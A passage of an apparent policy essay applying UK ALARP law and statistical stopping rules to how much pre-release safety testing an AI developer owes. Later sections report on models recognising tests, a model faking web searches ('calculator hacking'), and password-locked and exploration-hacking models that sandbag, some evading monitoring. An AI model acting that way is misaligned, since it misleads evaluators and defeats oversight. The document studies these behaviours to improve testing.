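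Repeating a search also becomes less worthwhile each time it finds nothing, because the hazard is then less likely to be there. In the original example, one round that finds nothing lowers *p* from 2% to about 1.8%, by Bayes' rule, and the next round is worth $7.2 million instead of $8 million. If every round costs $60 million and has the same 10% chance of finding whatever the earlier rounds missed, then at a factor of 10 the developer must run three rounds. The fourth would be worth $5.9 million, which would justify spending only $59 million.

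### The value of information

Decision theorists have a general method for valuing a test before running it, which is to calculate the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the result. They call this difference the value of information. In the example, a developer that releases the model without further testing expects a loss of 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. If it searches first and acts on what it finds, the expected loss falls to $92 million. The difference is $8 million, the same value the formula gives.

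The method also caps what the developer can be required to spend on searching for this class of hazard. A perfect search, with a *q* of 100%, would be worth $80 million, so at a factor of 10 the cap is $800 million.

Di Francesco and colleagues used this method to decide how much more to test their weld-reading model. Perfect knowledge of the model's reliability was worth up to £5,107 for 100 X-ray images of welds with missing metal, but nothing for images of sound welds, where no result would have changed which inspection method was cheapest. They regard the model's risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth, which amounts to a disproportion factor of one, lower than *Edwards* requires.

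For legal purposes, *r* has to describe what a developer would achieve if it met its duty to control the hazards it found, regardless of what this particular developer intends to do. If *r* depended on intentions, a developer determined to release its model whatever the tests showed would have an *r* of zero. Since a test has value only if it can change a decision, the formula would then excuse that developer from searching at all.

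### Disproportion factors in numbers

The courts have never put a number on gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE inspectors' rules of thumb come from figures that HSE gave in 1987 to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's withdrawn note for inspectors of major industrial sites gave minimum factors for the two ends of the range in which risks are tolerable only if they are ALARP. Rushton's slides gave a rough upper limit, and the pipeline operators' *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (UKOPA, 2026) recommends a single figure.

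| Source | Where it applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, Sizewell B inquiry | Risks to workers | Up to 3 |
| | Low risks to the public | 2 |
| | High risks to the public | 10 |
| HSE, withdrawn note | Risks close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| | Risks on the edge of unacceptable | At least 10 |
| Rushton | Major hazards generally | Rarely above about 30 |
| UKOPA | Pipelines | 10, unless the operator has its own figure |

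A high factor does not always mean high spending. The draft checklist that UKOPA holds gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 240. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year over the plant's 25-year life, so removing the danger is worth only £8,200, and a factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £82,000. The AI example produces far larger sums partly because *H* is larger and partly because a 2% chance of a serious undiscovered hazard is very high by the standards of a chemical plant.

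Choosing a factor for a new AI model is circular, because the factor rises with the risk and the search is supposed to reveal how large the risk is. One way to resolve this is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In the checklist's example, a company that wants to use a factor below 10 has to justify it. A developer that argues for 3 because its model is fairly safe therefore needs evidence of safety from searching. Until it has that evidence, 10 is the better starting point for hazards that could kill many members of the public.

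The gross disproportion test may change. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) made 47 recommendations to the Prime Minister for reforming nuclear regulation. One concerns gross disproportion and could affect safety law well outside the nuclear industry, according to the lawyer Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. The government is taking forward all 47 and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, Nuclear Engineering International reported. If the reforms lower the disproportion factor, developers could be required to search much less. In the example, the duty no longer applies once the factor falls below 7.5.

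### Which costs count

Searching takes staff and computing power, and it may delay release. Outside testing gives more people access to a sensitive model, and some tests can do harm. HSE does not let a duty-holder count all of this as part of the sacrifice.

The cost of a search includes the staff and computing power it needs. The checklist held by UKOPA excludes "gold plating" from the cost of a measure and deducts any savings the measure brings. These savings could be considerable for an AI developer, because the company also learns from capability elicitation what its model can do for customers, and it can often reuse tests built for one model on the next.

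Delay is usually the largest cost and the easiest to exaggerate. HSE's checklist distinguishes production that a company loses from production that it merely postpones. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still be extracted later, so the operator may claim little more than interest on the postponed income. If the developer in the example would still earn its $60 million, but a year later, the delay costs about $6 million at an interest rate of 10%, and the company must do the search whatever factor is applied. If a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, the company permanently loses the twenty days of sales and can count the full $60 million. This case is probably more common, because competitors' releases can make a model obsolete regardless of how long it has been on sale. Even then, HSE expects in the checklist that the company will show it could not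 have done the work while the plant was idle anyway. For a developer, the equivalent is testing while other teams prepare the product for launch.

The checklist does not let a duty-holder count costs that fall on other people. If a hospital lost a month's use of a helpful model because of further searching, the developer could not count that loss among its own costs. An economist might object that this test counts the public's safety but leaves out its convenience. The rule does at least prevent a company from inflating its costs by claiming lost benefits to society that nobody can check.

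A company also cannot justify a smaller search by saying that it lacks money. The nuclear regulator ONR, in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, tells its inspectors to ignore whether a duty-holder can afford a measure and to hold companies of every size to the same standard. A start-up that trains a frontier model must search as thoroughly as a large company whose model carries the same risks, although a month's delay may cost the start-up less because it has fewer sales to lose.

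Wider access and harmful tests can create risks to other people, and these risks should be subtracted from the benefit of the search. An outside tester might leak the model, or a model might damage a real computer system during a test. Under HSE's withdrawn note, inspectors subtracted added risk from the benefit of a measure only to the extent that the duty-holder controlled that risk. If outside access brought a one in 10,000 chance of a theft causing $5 billion of harm, the benefit in the example would fall from $8 million to $7.5 million. The developer would still have to do the search at a factor of 10, and should also look for a safer way to give access.

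HSE's approach counts only risks within the duty-holder's control, so a developer could not subtract the risks a rival creates from the benefit of its own search. This also weakens the familiar argument that if a careful developer delays its model, a careless rival will win the market and make everyone less safe. That may be true, and it may be a good reason for governments to regulate both companies.

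### Valuing a search before making it

*Edwards* already requires a developer to forecast what a search is worth, since the weighing has to come before the accident. Sceptics of this arithmetic point out that nobody knows the value until the search is over, when it may have found a hazard worth billions to discover or provided only reassurance. But a developer can base its forecast on evidence, estimating *p* from how often similar models have turned out to have the hazard and *q* from what share of deliberately planted hazards its tests catch.

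The more serious worry is that the company chooses the inputs. Rushton's slides quote a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who compared risk data to a captured spy who will say anything if tortured for long enough. One protection is to work out how low *p*, the chance of a hidden hazard, must be to justify refusing the search. In the example, with a factor of 10, it must be below 1.5%. The developer then has to persuade a regulator of one fairly specific claim, which a sceptic can test against the record of earlier models.

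HSE's draft checklist also allows for poor data. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, the fact that a measure narrowly fails the cost test is not compelling evidence that it is unreasonable. In the example, the cost is 2.5 times the limit at a disproportion factor of 3, so even there a developer that had used mid-range estimates could not confidently refuse. Estimates for AI hazards may be wrong by far more than a factor of 3, so a developer should refuse only if the cost exceeds the limit by a wide margin.

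### Hazards that nobody has imagined

It is harder to put a probability on a danger that nobody has thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers should do so anyway. They reviewed the published safety frameworks of five AI companies and found that none provided for any probability estimates. They think sound engineering requires putting a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and that the total should include "unknown unknowns".

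A developer can draw on experience for a guess of this kind, by counting how many past models turned out after release to have a serious hazard that nobody had listed. Suppose *p* is 10% on that count, *q* is only 2% for open-ended exploration, *r* is 0.5 and *H* is $1 billion. The benefit is then $1 million, which at a factor of 10 justifies $10 million of exploration, or a little over three days' delay in the earlier example. These inputs are too weak to prove that a developer has complied with the law, but using them is better than leaving the class out, which treats its value as zero and allots no time to it.

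Somebody may already know about some of these hazards. Collman and colleagues note that the petroleum industry often classes a risk as unknown when the institution did not expect it, even if somebody knew about it. Asking testers and engineers what worries them costs very little, and for hazards of that sort it may have a higher *q* than a month of red-teaming. The British cases do not require precautions against wholly unforeseeable dangers, even if the arithmetic would still favour searching for them.

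### Harm without a limit

If a hazard could end human life, *H* might seem infinite. Even a tiny chance of finding the hazard would then justify any amount of searching, and no developer could stop. The ALARP test that Feakins and colleagues favour can help only if *H* is finite.

Valuing lives at a finite sum removes the infinity. UKOPA's 2026 pipeline guide sets a minimum of about £2.5 million for preventing a death, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as £20 quadrillion. With the *q* and *r* from the earlier example, one more round of searching would be worth £1.6 million if *p* is one in a billion and £1.6 billion if *p* is one in a million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by testing a model, so the calculation gives very little guidance.

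Weighing the cost of further searching against what it may find may not be the right exercise at all. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites did not apply cost-benefit analysis to intolerable risks, which the operator had to reduce almost regardless of cost. If a developer believes that its model still carries a real chance of catastrophe after every available test, it should not release the model, and another month of the same tests would not change that. If the developer believes the chance is remote, it can stop searching when no available method has a realistic prospect of finding anything more, and money is then better spent on inventing new methods.

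### Spending the money on safeguards instead

A developer might accept these calculations and still argue that $60 million would do more good elsewhere. It could pay for stronger containment, a staged release or closer monitoring of users, all of which may also protect against hazards that the search would miss.

If further searching and monitoring are both reasonably practicable, the law usually requires the developer to do both. HSE's withdrawn note required duty-holders to implement every reasonably practicable option, and inspectors could not accept a less protective one on the grounds that it was much cheaper. The usual reason for choosing between them is that a company cannot afford both, but ONR refuses to consider what a company can afford.

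The objection is stronger when one measure changes the value of the other. Suppose that releasing the model to a small group of vetted customers first would cut *H* from $5 billion to $1 billion. The search would then be worth $1.6 million, and at a factor of 10 the developer would no longer have to carry it out before that first stage. However, a safeguard that the developer has not yet built, such as planned monitoring, does not reduce *H*. Safeguards chosen without a search may also address the wrong hazard. For example, a company might filter questions about biological viruses when the model's undiscovered capability is breaking into computer systems.

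A developer cannot quickly buy more of some resources, such as specialists' time. If only a dozen specialists can both test the model and design its safeguards, each week they spend testing delays the safeguards. The developer then has to start with whichever work prevents the most harm per week of their time. This can justify postponing further searching, but the developer must still do it afterwards if it is still reasonably practicable.

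### Cheaper testing

AI models can now write test questions, play the part of an attacker and grade the answers, which makes many tests cheaper. As the cost of a test falls, some searches that were grossly disproportionate cease to be so. Take the repeated rounds described earlier, at a factor of 10, and suppose that every round finds nothing:

| Cost of each round | Rounds the developer owes | Total cost |
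|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 3 | $180 million |
| $30 million | 10 | $300 million |
| $6 million | 25 | $150 million |

Halving the price of a round more than triples the number of rounds the developer must run, so its total spending rises. When the price falls to a tenth of the original, the developer must do about eight times as much searching as at first but pays slightly less for it in total. A company that runs the same tests and keeps the savings when testing gets cheaper may therefore fall below the standard.

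HSE's approach to technology supports the same conclusion. The duty to keep risks under review is ongoing, and HSE recognised, in a note it has since withdrawn, that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. Inspectors expected companies to adopt that standard unless they could show unequivocally that doing so would be grossly disproportionate.

The table overstates the value of automation because it assumes that each round has a fresh 10% chance of finding what the others missed. A thousand automated attacks that all use the same few tricks are closer to one round than to a thousand. Cheap tests therefore increase the amount of searching required of a developer mainly when they explore something new. They also do little to reduce delay unless they are faster as well as cheaper, and people may still need weeks to read the results. However, the same tools are available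 to anyone who wants to misuse the model. If automation makes a hidden capability easier for attackers to find, the expected harm from leaving it undiscovered rises, and the developer is required to search more even if its own costs have not fallen.

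## Estimating how much a search has missed

The cost formula for further searching depends on *p*, the chance that a model has a hazard the tests so far have missed. Statisticians can estimate how much a search has missed, and ecologists and software engineers have long used their methods. A developer could use them in a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which a search may end. The right method depends on whether the tests have found nothing, have found several kinds of failure, or were run by two teams working separately.

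### When the tests find nothing

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *f* of trials. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A developer that sends a model 3,000 varied requests for help with making a poison, and gets 3,000 refusals, can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

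The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the requests users will send, and that the tester recognises every failure. Three thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) points out that a test with no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero. One of its examples comes from anti-scheming research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which a model never misgraded work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, it might still do so as often as about once in 930 runs.

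Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean prompts can rule out a failure rate of 1%. AdvBench, a public test set of 520 prompts, is more than large enough for that, but a clean result on it is weak evidence about rarer harms. If a tester initially thought failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 were equally likely, 520 clean prompts would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

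Using better testers can achieve more than adding prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a red team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. One failure by that team is as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses to prompts from an ordinary test set for a one-in-1,000 harm. To show that it searched enough, a developer therefore needs evidence that its testers would probably have succeeded if the danger had been there, as well as a count of prompts.

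### When the tests keep finding new kinds of failure

A long test of a chatbot or coding agent usually turns up several kinds of failure. The developer can fix those, and then needs to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. Suppose 50,000 test sessions expose 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which occur only once. The estimate is 12/50,000, or 0.024%, so about one session in 4,200 would show a new kind of failure. The kinds seen once matter because the test nearly missed them, and if there are many, it probably missed others.

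Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, suggest that software developers keep testing until the estimate falls below the risk they will tolerate. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true probability averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of runs.

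A developer that wants 95% confidence has to add a margin. One general formula, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz, gives a margin of

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*),

where *γ* is the accepted chance of error. For 50,000 sessions and a *γ* of 5%, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points, more than ninety times the estimate itself. The formula is so cautious because it has to hold for any pattern of failures. But it shows how little a developer can guarantee from a figure as reassuring as 0.024%.

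A developer that checks the estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it falls below the threshold may stop too early, because the estimate fluctuates by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was tighter than one based on Good–Turing that is valid for only one check. Of the methods here, it comes closest to a stopping rule that a developer could write down before testing and defend afterwards.

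All these figures depend on what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer that treats a leaked password and a leaked bank number as one kind will record fewer kinds seen only once, and can stop testing sooner. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. That definition suits a safety duty because it counts exactly the failures that call for another precaution. The developer should settle the definition before testing starts.

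The estimate also gives a spelling mistake the same weight as instructions for a weapon, a limitation that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge for software bugs. A developer could count only severe failures, but there may be so few that it has to use the rule of three instead.

### When two teams search separately

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works for estimating the number of faults in software when inspectors look for them independently. If two teams find *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b*/*m*.

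Suppose a developer's own team finds 30 hazards and an external evaluator finds 20, with 12 hazards on both lists. The evaluator has found 12 of the developer's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The two teams have found 38 different hazards between them, so about 12 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. An overlap of 10 would have implied 20 unfound hazards, and an overlap of 14 only about seven.

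The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Red teams seldom meet those conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's make-up and instructions can greatly influence which risks it covers, and red-teaming may miss important classes of risk. Suppose the model in the example really has 80 hazards, and 30 of them require knowledge of industrial control systems that neither team has. The teams' findings would not change, so the estimate would still be 50, but 42 hazards would remain unfound instead of 12.

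Dividing the work causes the opposite error. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on computer security, they may have only two findings in common, and the formula then gives a total of 300. To use capture–recapture, a developer has to let both teams search the same areas without sharing notes, which means paying for some work twice. The external team should also have a different background from the developer's own staff, because a large overlap may otherwise mean only that both teams think alike.

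### The price of rare failures

A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many samples to find. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that each message is an independent trial and that the model handles a billion messages a day.

| One failure in | Chance that a million samples include it | Samples for a 95% chance | Failures a day in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 messages | Over 99.9% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
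| 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million | 100 |
| 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 10 |

A test of a million messages would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, but at a billion messages a day the failure would happen about 100 times daily. A test of 30 million would probably find it, though whether a test that large is reasonable depends on the cost per sample. If generating and grading a chat reply costs one cent, the test would cost $300,000, which would be hard to call grossly disproportionate for a serious hazard. If each sample is a long agent session costing $20, the test would cost $600 million. False alarms add work, since a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce about 3,000 of them alongside about three real failures.

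*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that safety tests often take only one reply to each prompt, and that even hundreds of replies are probably too few to show how prone a model is to misbehave.

Extrapolation can reduce the amount of testing needed. A prompt that a model normally refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance, *e*, for each prompt in a test set and converted it into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *e*). For the highest scores, the share *S* of prompts scoring above *ψ* roughly follows the line log *S* = *aψ* + *b*. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 for dangerous chemical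 and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

They tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect it to work for a deployment a million times larger, such as a billion prompts forecast from 1,000, but did not check this. The line is also sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test, because it is fitted to only ten data points.

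Reichherzer and colleagues take another approach to failures that safety training has made rare. They mathematically reverse the effect of the training until the failure is common, measure how often it occurs, and use that to calculate its rate in the trained model. With at most about 1,000 graded samples, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, which might take hundreds of thousands of samples to measure directly. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires detailed access to the model before and after safety training, which developers have but outsiders often lack.

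Both methods measure a failure that somebody has already described. Discovering an unknown one can take far more resources, as software engineers found with fuzzing, which feeds a program automatically generated inputs until it crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

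A developer has some reason to stop searching once new bugs become much harder to find, because they are also harder to find for an attacker using the same method. In Böhme and Falk's example, a company raises its fuzzing capacity a hundredfold and finds five new critical bugs. After it fixes them, an attacker with a hundred times the company's expanded capacity would find at most five more.

However, the attacker may have a better method. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, which gave firms access to a frontier AI model. The firms disclosed more vulnerabilities in their products, including complex ones that no automatic test can confirm, and the evidence suggested that the increase came from new discoveries rather than a backlog of known flaws. When one method stops finding hazards, a developer has reason to stop using it, but a different kind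 of searcher may still find many more.

### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how a model will behave after release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and replaces the final reply with one from the new model. It uses automated graders to count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and an automated audit to look for unknown kinds. After release, it runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates with its forecasts.

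The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance, and tested the method retrospectively on earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives a more reserved account of the forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then revised them after release because they had improved the method, but before they had seen the results. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with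 seven for OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviours, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

The study found one new kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI noticed this only after release, but its audit of a simulated launch later found the behaviour, so running the simulation beforehand would have caught it in time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can probably fix.

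OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times daily. The threshold for ruling out a new kind of misbehaviour was higher, at about one in 35,000. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in 700,000 real conversations would have a rate below one in 233,000. But Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which raised the threshold.

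They also left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the main results provide little evidence about hazards in those uses. In a separate trial, they replayed 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using another model to simulate the files and tools. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

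Deployment Simulation matters for reasonable practicability because most of its cost comes at the start. Once a developer has built the system, it can test more conversations by buying more computing power, so it would struggle to justify a small sample. A developer without its own users could start with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data.

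### Attackers and new uses

The estimates hold for future use only if that use resembles the test, and attackers deliberately make it different. A prompt that would appear once in ten million ordinary messages can become common within a day if someone finds that it works and posts it online.

More trials do not solve this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that halving the excess failure rate a test can rule out takes about four times as many trials, and that even the stricter test cannot constrain an attacker who acts after it ends. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also do not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

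*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating red-team results as evidence about the particular search the testers ran. Before relying on the results, a decision-maker should state what kind of attacker the tests represented, the test budget, the acceptable uncertainty and which routes of attack nobody tried. A stopping rule for deliberate misuse could use the same list. For example, a developer might stop once a team with specialist skills and a month of access has failed to get useful help with a weapon. That would support a claim about attackers with similar resources, but not about a government laboratory that could spend a year trying.

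Ordinary users also change their behaviour. Conversations with an older model contain few requests for things it could not do, so replaying them may miss hazards from a new ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test tasks and real use, but only if the developer knows what the difference is.

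### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a test that finds no hazards may not predict how the model behaves in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied this ability in 37 openly available models and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness was measured.

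*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be the correct answer to a test, but it decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and it did so.

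The error can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences. A developer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin to its results.

Evaluation awareness also undermines the assumption that trials are independent. Kaur points out that if a model uses the same strategy whenever it detects a test, repeating the test adds little information. Ten thousand clean trials might then provide little more evidence than one, and the rule of three would give a false limit.

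More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from traditional tests. A developer that can run realistic tests at reasonable cost has little excuse for relying only on tests that its model almost always recognises.

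### Failures that nobody counts

Every estimate here starts from a list of failures that a person or an automated grader has recognised. If a coding agent inserts a flaw that looks like ordinary code and the graders miss it, the session counts as clean. Good–Turing can estimate the chance of a new kind of failure only among kinds that the graders would notice. Running more sessions does not help, because the graders miss the flaw every time.

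Deployment Simulation reduces this problem by auditing for misbehaviour outside its 20 categories. However, Williams and colleagues explain that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

A developer can partly measure how often its graders miss failures by planting some in the test records without telling the graders what to look for. If the graders miss half of the planted failures, the developer should assume that they also miss at least half of the real failures of similar subtlety, and roughly double its estimated rates for those failures. But someone has to think of each planted failure, so this method can't measure how often the graders would miss a kind of harm that nobody at the company has thought of.

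## How hard to try before concluding that a model lacks a capability

Developers often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's computer network. They set it a series of tasks, and if it fails them all, they conclude that the hazard is absent. Although a single success would prove that the model has the ability, failure proves only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. The result may understate the model's ability because the testers did not bring it out, which is called under-elicitation.

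A model that fails a test of breaking into a computer network may still be dangerous, for three reasons. The testers may have stopped it after ten minutes or given it no network-scanning software. The model may have performed below its ability because of its training or because it detected that it was being tested. Or it may be unable to do the task now but able to do it later, when somebody publishes better software for running it.

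### Testers who do too little

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's score depends on the effort put into testing it. The institute gave models far more tokens (words or parts of words) than usual for each attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain across six models from raising the usual token limit.

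| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

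The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The hacking results matter more for safety. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a competitor proves a break-in by retrieving hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a developer that keeps the same token limit may underestimate each new model's abilities by more than the last.

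Feedback also made repeated attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails, while somebody trying to grow a virus may wait days for it. Testers should give a model whatever feedback the real task would provide.

A developer can use these curves to decide when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at the current rate. If the last doubling raised a score from 40% to 41%, the rate is 1/log₁₀2, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, which is still above that threshold. A developer could keep raising the token limit until the curve flattens or the cost exceeds anything a likely attacker would spend. But a curve can also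 flatten because the software running the model is poor, so testers have to read the failed attempts as well.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote testing guidelines that distinguish spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it, for instance when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer unchecked with most of its tokens unused. Testers must fix these failures or count them as successes. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Testers try in good faith to overcome real failures on practice tasks, but count them as failures in the final test.

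Under the guidelines, testers may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either every major type of failure or the five most important causes, if new types then keep appearing. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a steady supply of new failures is a reason to continue, because a chatbot that keeps misbehaving in new ways probably has more hazards to find. In a capability test it can justify stopping, because a model that keeps failing at a break-in in new ways is probably bad at break-ins.

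METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Their main advantage for a safety duty is that an outsider can check compliance by reading the transcripts. The testers also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong.

### Models that hold back

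Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one team could detect it in five models prepared by another. The second team had trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The first team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging.

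Extra training worked much better. After training on one correct worked example of a test, both sandbagging models recovered their full hidden ability on it. The testers still judged only two of the five models correctly in this second phase, partly because they ran out of time to try the method on one sandbagger and because honest models sometimes improved too.

Those false alarms matter less for a safety duty than they did in the game, because a developer mainly needs to know what its model can do. The developer can use the higher score without knowing whether the model had been hiding a capability.

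However, one kind of training may not be enough to reveal a capability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning. This method rewards successful attempts, so it has nothing to reward if a model never makes one. On biosecurity and AI research tasks, the models kept their scores low throughout, but training on worked examples quickly recovered the ability. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning alone could therefore mistake concealment for inability. For a serious hazard, it should use at least two methods that work differently.

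Researchers built the concealment into all these models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to unlock. Reading a model's written reasoning may not expose sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, which push the model to evade monitoring, Astra could strategically underperform without being detected. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore poor evidence of full effort, although these tests don't show that Astra strategically underperforms unprompted.

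### Abilities that grow after release

A model's abilities can increase without anyone training a new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, better prompts or software that breaks a task into steps. They estimated that getting the same improvement from training would have taken over five times as much computing power for most techniques, and over twenty times for some. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

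Those estimates came from published results for 2023 systems rather than new experiments. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* still cites the range of five to twenty, but later measurements don't support one multiplier for every task. In the institute's tests of larger token budgets, the average gain ranged from 0.3 to almost 12 points.

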